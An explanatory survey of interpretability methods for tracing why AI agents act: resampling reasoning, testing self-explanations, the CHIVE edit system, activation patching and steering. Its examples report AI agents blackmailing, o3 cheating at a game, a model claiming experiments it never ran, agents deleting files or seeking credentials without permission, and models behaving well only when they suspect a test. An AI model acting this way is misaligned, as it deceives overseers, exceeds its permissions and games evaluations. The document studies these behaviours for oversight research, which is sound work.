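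Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and in a whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that might discourage the agent, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Off-policy edits hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while on-policy edits had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour completely.

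They also checked how the text immediately around each edit changed. The table includes maths problems, which they tested separately.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect / plan changed | Maths: no effect / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
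| Same model, different run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the two decision scenarios, off-policy edits changed the agent's immediate plan in 62% to 79% of cases but had little effect on its final action. The agent apparently often followed the new thought briefly before returning to its earlier course. Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so even a sentence in the model's own style must still fit the context.

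Better fit with the surrounding text may also explain part of the advantage. The handwritten sentences were generic, while the resampled ones could address what the agent had just written. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows a far-fetched idea about getting hold of Johnson's passcode. An equally specific handwritten objection might have worked better than "I'm not sure".

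These results weaken some conclusions from older studies, many of which used handwritten edits. If an edit has no effect, the model may have ignored or corrected it, so the original reasoning could still have mattered. This probably happened with Khanzadeh's agent, which often flagged a reversed premise and went back to its first position. But much of the older evidence comes from maths, where handwritten edits had a visible local effect more often than resampled ones. Edits can also overstate how much the reasoning mattered, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argued when text editing changed their model's answers more often than patching did.

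### Moving biased reasoning to a clean prompt

An influence that the model doesn't mention could lead it to settle on an answer at once and then write a justification, or could bias many small choices as it reasons. Macar and colleagues tested these possibilities using multiple-choice questions with hints that a professor favoured a wrong answer.

They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

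As Macar and colleagues moved more of the biased reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently. They call this "nudged reasoning" and consider it a genuine but biased process.

The hinted answer's probability was bound to rise somewhat, because the researchers chose chains that ended in that answer, and any reasoning that leads to an answer makes it more likely along the way. The gradualness of the rise is better evidence for nudging than the rise itself. A comparison with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of this gradual pattern is due to the hint.

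Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They varied only the candidate's name, to suggest different ethnicities and genders. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought and resampled once from each sentence. They then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences, which takes far fewer continuations per chain.

The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview by as much as 7.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared names suggesting a Black woman and a White man, and used a statistical model to attribute an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions to which sentences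 appeared in the reasoning. This figure is observational, since the researchers did not control which sentences the AI wrote.

### Criticisms and alternatives

The KL divergence doesn't measure whether a sentence makes an outcome more or less likely. A sentence scores 0.51 whether it raises the refund rate from 50% to 90% or lowers it from 50% to 10%. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) add that shifts between irrelevant outcomes can inflate the score, and that the similarity filter becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If 97 of 100 replacement sentences are near-copies, the comparison depends on three continuations.

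Du and colleagues instead measure how much a step changes the chance that the model reaches the answer it actually gave. Shen and colleagues took the same approach with whole steps of coding agents. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes this chance by more than 10 percentage points. They pool evidence from neighbouring steps because testing hundreds of steps separately would produce many false positives.

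By this standard, only about 2% of the steps in a small Qwen model's maths solutions were consequential. Steps that dealt with uncertainty were again among the most influential in correct solutions. But when the model reasoned at length, calculations were also among the most influential. This only partly agrees with the ranking in *Thought Anchors*.

Readers can't easily tell which steps matter. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. Its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change the first time, but rose from 52% to 94% the second time, when it found a sign error. LLM judges that read only the text did little better than random guessing at finding consequential steps. Models trained for the task did much better on wrong solutions, but still poorly on correct ones. In correct solutions, at most 16% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5%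 were consequential, or up to 29% on a set of problems unlike those they had trained on.

This approach gives a score of zero to the step where a model carries out a necessary calculation if the model was almost certain to do so, because the step adds nothing to an outcome that was already assured. Du and colleagues defend this as the right result for their purpose, but a score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without the step.

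Du and colleagues also tested a suggestive cue in questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. The cue seems to have settled most answers before the reasoning began, whereas in the transplant experiment the bias built up gradually. An important difference from that experiment is that Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while the model continued. The model also agreed with their cue 95% of the time, so individual sentences had little room to change the answer.

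*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Ending the reasoning at that step shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The method measures the probability of each answer at the end of a step, much like forcing an early answer. It could therefore place the commitment too late in cases like the base-16 problem, where the model chose the approach that led to its answer before it had calculated that answer.

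*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling as compute-intensive and unable to show how one sentence affects another. The second objection is too strong, because Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present than when the model replaces it. But this measures the total effect, so it can't isolate a direct link between the two sentences.

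### From sentences to long agent runs

The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each position produces more than 14,000 continuations per solution. An agent may write that many sentences before each of fifty actions, and each continuation may also have to run the agent's tools. Companies that offer their models only through an online service may not let users restart the reasoning partway through.

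*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, published in January 2026, avoids both problems by treating each action as the unit. OpenAI's o3 played a version of noughts and crosses against a program it could not beat unaided, and it could buy hints or cheat. In the logs, cheating tended to follow attempts to read the opponent's code. The researchers resampled 20 times before and after each action in four runs. They found that trying to read the code made o3 more likely to cheat, even though the attempt failed and gave it no new information. Starting the practice game made it more likely to take a hint. Trying to read the code did not have the same effect on GPT-5.

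With 20 continuations on each side, differences of up to about 30 percentage points can arise by chance, although the same pattern appeared in all four runs. The researchers could not explain why a failed attempt mattered. They concluded that actions help find where a run branches but can be too coarse to explain the model's thinking. They suggested looking at individual sentences around that point.

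*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent called ROME, reports that success on long tasks typically depends on a few "crucial forks", such as choosing the right tool or correctly reading an important result. Resampling sentences only at these forks would be far more practical. But the forks are hard to find without resampling everything, since the judges that Du and colleagues tested could seldom recognize consequential steps from the text alone.

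## Asking the agent afterwards and testing its answer

Asking the agent why it acted takes only one continuation, while resampling a chain of thought can take thousands. The investigator adds a question to the end of the log, such as "Why did you refund this order?", and the model writes a reply, called a self-explanation. The refund agent might answer that the item arrived damaged and that company policy covers damaged items.

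The model produces a self-explanation as it produces any other text, by reading the log, including its own earlier messages, and writing a likely continuation. It can therefore give a plausible account without any information about what the action depended on. But when the same model processes the same text, it may also have the activations that led to the action, which an outside reader lacks, and these can influence its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that having these activations gives a model an advantage in explaining itself.

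People can also give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Whether a model knows more than its reader

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people must infer it from your face or what you tell them. To test whether a model has this kind of access, researchers compare its reports about itself with reports about it from an outsider who has the same text.

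What looks like self-knowledge is often knowledge that an outside observer has too. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify the temperature at which it had just written a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a follow-up in which four models were no better at judging the temperature of their own sentences than that of one another's. High temperatures tend to produce strange sentences, which any reader can notice.

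Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two other results. In one experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh et al. found that a simple classifier given only the input text did at least as well. When they used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

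The other result came from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added the internal pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition that left the activations alone but made the prompt strange, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Two openly available models that had reproduced Claude's results often reported injected thoughts in this condition too. They also failed to tell the two situations apart when the researchers offered both as options. These models may have detected only that something was unusual. The Claude model in the original experiment might have done better, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it.

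### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Even a model that could detect an injected thought might not be able to explain correctly why it issued a refund. An investigator needs a way to score its explanations when the true cause is unknown. The usual measure is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the agent would do if the situation were different.

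Suppose the refund agent says it paid because the item was damaged. From that explanation, a reader would predict no refund if the customer had complained only about the colour. The investigator changes the complaint to one about colour, leaves the rest of the message alone, and finds that the agent still pays. The wrong prediction counts against the explanation, even if the investigator does not know about the planted instruction that caused the refund.

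Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a number. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

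$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.3. A gain of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions less accurate. Subtracting $A_0$, the accuracy without the explanation, matters because a predictor can often guess correctly from the original answer alone.

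Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. The questions in most pairs differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped the five predictors, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

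The score also depends on which changes the investigator tries. An explanation that names the true cause gets no credit if none of the changes affects that cause. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and LLM judges, but how much they helped varied with how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

Judging an explanation by how convincing it sounds is a poor substitute for testing it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit the input in a way that would change their own decision. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits smaller and more like what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

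Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But the substitute model was explaining its own decision, which it may have made for different reasons. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model can explain itself better than an outsider who has studied its behaviour.

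### CHIVE

Questions about heart disease have a short list of possible causes, but an ordinary conversation can have hundreds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search for them. Their system, released in August 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

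1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. It generates 30 new answers for each, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
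4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a computer script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first value, then adds the second value. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that it returned 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30. CHIVE tried several other edits, with roughly these results:

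| Edit | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename the parameters upper and lower | 57% |
| Ask the model to find bugs in the function | 43% |
| Rename them range and offset | 20% |
| Rename only max, as a | 17% |
| Rename them multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename only min, as offset | 7% |
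| Rename them a and b | 3% |

Gemma apparently expected a function with parameters called max and min to return numbers between those limits. The mistake depended on both names, since replacing either one nearly eliminated it. CHIVE's report also lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to be helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured rates.

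CHIVE can also expose false reasons in a chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned investigations into a test by writing claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. With 30 answers per version, the 95% interval around a measured difference can extend about 25 points either way, so the gap between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels. The false claims are plausible because they come from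 edits that the investigator thought worth trying. They also balanced the true and false claims and removed any that had vague mechanisms, did not reproduce or involved edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### Reading activations did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behaviour. A predictor read the log and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each feature.

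The table shows results for Gemma. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Log and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Log and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
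| Log and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see these in the log. The outputs almost never connected the two. For the natural-language autoencoder, the output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims.

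Some of the autoencoder's outputs were misleading. In one run, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which was the default value in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

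Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits to this result. Anyone with access to the model could answer these questions by running the edit, so the test is only a proxy for cases where nobody can. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as fooling a grader, might be easier to identify in activations. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve.

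Developers mainly use these tools to investigate what a model believed, for example whether it thought bypassing a permission check was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues argue that finding such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check without it, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence.

### Training models to predict themselves

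The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints suggested an answer to an exam question, and others gave the user's opinion on who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer.

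Each cell below shows how often the model answered yes when the hint had mattered, then how often it answered yes when the hint had not mattered. A perfect model would score 100% and 0%. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same logs.

| | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, personal conflicts | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
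| Qwen3.5-397B, personal conflicts | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so their answers contained little information. Both improved with training, although the large model still missed most of the cases where a hint had mattered. It had learned more than its yes-or-no answers showed, because the probabilities behind them separated the cases better than the answers did. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

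This improvement could occur without introspection if the model learned from the claims how it tends to behave. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on claims about Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no evidence that either had privileged access to its own workings.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Researchers working with the AI research group Transluce trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The separate role let them reward accurate answers while keeping the assistant's behaviour close to the original. They tested the observer on detecting lies, sycophancy, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour.

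| Who answers the question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| A stronger model that reads the log | 0.828 |
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Two other models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's internal states. But those two models did much worse than a model that read the log without this training, so they may have been poor at the task for other reasons. A fairer comparison would give the training data to the stronger reader. The tests also covered only one assistant and yes-or-no questions. The training still looks promising as a practical method. It even raised the assistant's score from 0.776 to 0.892 when the assistant was asked directly.

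Earlier results are also mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models could predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data could, but found no such advantage with planted hints. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage with hints, using the same two small models as Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile or that more varied tasks may need more training data.

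Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which makes the training labels out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's explanations of hinted answers tracked its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels still matched that behaviour, but became unreliable when 60% or fewer did.

### Open-ended explanations

Training has helped less with the question "Why did you do that?", which requires the model to find a hypothesis, whereas a yes-or-no question already contains one. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models to write CHIVE's full explanations of their behaviour. On hinted questions, the large model's accuracy in judging whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model did not improve. On new CHIVE cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which did better with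 the log alone. The trained models often proposed, with great confidence, specific edits that would not have worked.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) also had much more success with planted hints than with ordinary questions. Their method trains the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It rewards reasoning that lets another model predict the answer to an altered question, and has the model rewrite reasoning that fails this test. After training, one model wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" before agreeing with a user who had eaten her husband's doughnut.

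The score for detecting a planted hint's influence rose by 35 points. Accuracy in predicting the model's answers to ordinary variations of a question, such as changing "most" to "least", rose by only 2 points. The hint score uses a different scale because it combines detections with avoided false alarms, but the gap is too large for the difference in scale to explain. On two of the four datasets, the small gain on ordinary questions came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning.

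Training on hints didn't carry over to ordinary questions, or even to hints against an answer. In one model, the detection score rose from 34 to 72 for hints that favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. A model that has learned to report one kind of influence may therefore still fail to report others.

### When a self-explanation is worth having

If an investigator can run the experiment, a self-explanation is mainly useful for deciding what to test. It takes one reply, while a CHIVE investigation takes 150 to 450 new answers from the model under study. A company could ask its agent about every odd run and test only the most worrying explanations.

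It makes sense to ask an outside model for hypotheses as well as the agent. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours from an earlier study that had used a natural-language autoencoder to look for their causes. They described only the behaviours to two older Claude models. At least 60% of the time, each model's first three guesses included the cause reported in the study.

The results from training suggest asking the agent about particular edits as well as asking why it acted. For example, an investigator can ask, "Would you have paid if the customer had left out the last sentence?" and check the answer by deleting the sentence and rerunning the agent. This only works if the investigator already suspects that sentence, so an open question is still useful for finding sentences to test.

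Self-explanations could matter most where no good experiment is possible. One of CHIVE's developers gives two examples while defending tools that read activations, in a discussion of the CHIVE post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

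Nobody can check a self-explanation directly in such cases, so its credibility depends on how well the model's explanations have predicted experimental results elsewhere. That record may not apply when the model has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear reason to mislead, and they leave open how their results relate to models that do. Developers could make the problem worse by rewarding an assistant according to what its observer reports. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against this because it could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

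## Intervening on a model's internal activations

An agent may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Editing the prompt may not remove that belief, and the agent's own account of why it acted may be wrong. An investigator with access to the model's weights can try to change the belief directly by altering the model's activations while it runs.

Investigators first read the activations with probes, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders to find out what to alter. These tools show what information is present, but the model may not use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewording some prompts made a model worse than chance at telling tests from real use, yet a probe trained only on the original wording could still separate the two from the model's activations, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

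Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of reading activations without intervening on them. An early version of the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and told the user that one strategy won "decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. At those words, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This suggests that the model represented the claim as false, but it doesn't show whether that representation affected what it wrote. In CHIVE's tests, such descriptions did not help predict which edits would change a behaviour.

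### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. To trace how the planted instruction leads to a refund, an investigator would do the following:

1. Write two versions of the customer's message, one with the instruction and one with a harmless sentence of the same length, so that the words line up.
2. Run the model on both versions up to the decision and store the activations.
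3. Run the harmless version again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the other run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how much of the difference between the two original runs this restores.

Let m be the log-odds of refunding rather than declining. The normalised effect of the patch is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{m_{\text{instruction}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

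An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it had the full effect of the instruction. If the probability of a refund is 90% with the instruction and 5% without it, m is 2.20 and −2.94 respectively. A patch that raises m from −2.94 to 1.17 has an effect of 4.11/5.14, or 0.80. The table shows invented results for three patches.

| Activations copied into the harmless run | m | Refund probability | Normalised effect |
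|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.94 | 5% | 0 |
| Layer 10, at the planted sentence | 1.68 | 84% | 0.90 |
| Layer 10, at the last word before the decision | −2.43 | 8% | 0.10 |
| Layer 25, at the last word before the decision | 1.17 | 76% | 0.80 |

In this example, the instruction's influence is still mostly at the instruction sentence in layer 10, and by layer 25 it has moved to the place where the model produces its decision. The three effects add up to 1.8 because the same information passes through more than one of these places, so they are not shares of responsibility. Their sizes also depend on whether they are measured in log-odds or probability. A patch that closes half the gap in log-odds raises the refund probability from 5% to 41%, which closes only 42% of the gap in probability.

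Copying an activation from the run with the instruction into the run without it shows whether that activation is enough to cause the refund. Copying in the opposite direction shows whether the refund depends on it. The results can differ if the model stores the same information in two places.

The patching experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane on written reasoning steps included controls. Patching after the model had given its answer never changed the answer, as expected. Patching in a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases. The effect of patching a step depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, it worked in the early and middle layers but was gone by layer 20 of 36, probably because the information had already passed to the later text. An investigator who tried only a late layer would have missed the effect. In the earliest layers,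 though, a patch does little more than swap one word for another.

### Mediation, ablation and steering

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", they measured how strongly the model favoured "she" over "he". Changing "nurse" to "man" gave the total effect. To find the indirect effect through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken for "man". In symbols,

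$$IE_M = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x),$$

where x is the original prompt, x′ the changed one, and M(x′) the value of component M under the changed prompt. They found that the bias passed mainly through a small part of the network. This indirect effect can differ from the total effect minus the direct effect, because a component's influence may depend on the rest of the prompt.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Steering adds a direction to the activations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) writes it as

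$$\tilde h = h + \lambda v,$$

where h is the original activation, v a direction that should correspond to some concept, and λ the strength. A negative λ suppresses the concept. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Steering is easy to apply throughout a run, but unlike patching, it may create states that no input would produce.

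### Testing a whole mechanism

A successful patch shows that a location affects the model's behavior, but not what the model computes there. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2021, tests a complete hypothesis about the mechanism. The investigator writes the hypothesis as a small structural causal model, matches its variables to locations in the network, and checks whether the causal model and the network respond the same way to the same interventions.

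Suppose an investigator proposes that the refund agent works out whether the item is damaged and whether the policy covers it, and pays only if both are true. One customer has a damaged item that the policy doesn't cover. Another has an undamaged item that it does cover. The agent declines both requests. The investigator then copies the activations that supposedly represent coverage from the undamaged item's run into the damaged item's run. If the proposal is right, the agent should now issue a refund. That would be strong evidence for the proposal because neither original run produced one.

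Researchers usually report the share of such swaps in which the network's decision matches the small model's prediction. This share can be misleadingly high, because a patch that does nothing can still match many predictions. If half the items are damaged and the policy covers half the items, independently of damage, swapping coverage between random pairs should change the decision only a quarter of the time, so a patch that does nothing would score 75%.

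Geiger and colleagues tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT, an early language model, matched parts of a proposed mechanism, while a simpler network matched none of it. Even a perfect match would not rule out other mechanisms that fit the same data.

### One feature behind two kinds of bad answer

Patching and ablation require an investigator to know roughly where to look, which is difficult when a sparse autoencoder has two million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how they narrowed the search at OpenAI. They measure a feature's role in an answer by how much the loss, the negative log-probability of that answer, would rise if they set the feature to its average level. Testing every feature separately would take too much computation,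 so they estimate the rise from the slope of the loss:

$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big),$$

where a is the activation, ā its average, d the feature's direction and g the gradient of the loss. Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of a feature, and the feature is 4 units above its average. Removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.8, making the answer about 2.2 times less likely. The estimate is poor if the slope changes much over those 4 units.

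Researchers first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Using 35 pairs of bad and good answers to the same prompts, they chose the 100 features that most favoured the bad answers, then steered with each one as a separate test. They did the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with outrage and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Steering well-behaved models with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, the largest effects of any feature they tested. Random features served as controls.

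Those figures show that the feature can produce the behaviour in a model that lacked it. Suppression is a better test of why the original models misbehaved, and suppressing many of the chosen features improved those models' answers. Suppression worked for more of these features than for those chosen only because their activity differed most between the bad and good models. The feature's connection to tone complicates the results because the LLM judge may see an inflammatory answer as misaligned whatever produced it.

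### Why an agent took destructive actions

Anthropic applied steering to agents' actual decisions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers collected internal coding sessions in which a model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each log just before the action, steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview and resampled what it did next.

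Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

In unsteered runs, the positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than in similar runs where the model stopped to think, and the negative emotions and careful traits were less active. This makes it more plausible that steering had altered something the model normally uses. The comparison is still observational, so a confounder could explain the difference.

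Another case shows the value of steering a feature in both directions. An agent was searching a running program's memory for credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the agent pursue its task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced this behaviour, because the agent more often recognized the danger and refused. Anthropic suspects the feature represents both the action and disapproval of it. An investigator who had only amplified the feature would have concluded that it simply protects against the behaviour.

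### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Developers most often use such interventions to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a study that supports this approach. Researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use, so they already knew how its behaviour differed between the two. Steering made the model write code in tests as it did in real use. According to MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, this worked even when the prompt contained a cue that it was a test, and with a steering direction taken from the model before the extra training.

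Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* included such experiments in 2025. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one result: suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that suppressing three related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, but hardly affected power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

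In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos 5, using 200 test scenarios chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. It added five control directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

| Direction suppressed | Mentions of a test | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell | Rose |
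| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rose |
| Test rather than ordinary conversation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Five unrelated controls | No consistent change | Effects as large as the top row's or smaller |

The controls weaken the evidence considerably. Even if the direction for behaving differently when observed were no different from an arbitrary one, it would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. An investigator would need at least 19 controls to reduce that chance to 5%. The fall in mentions of a test is more specific to this direction, since the controls had no consistent effect on such mentions.

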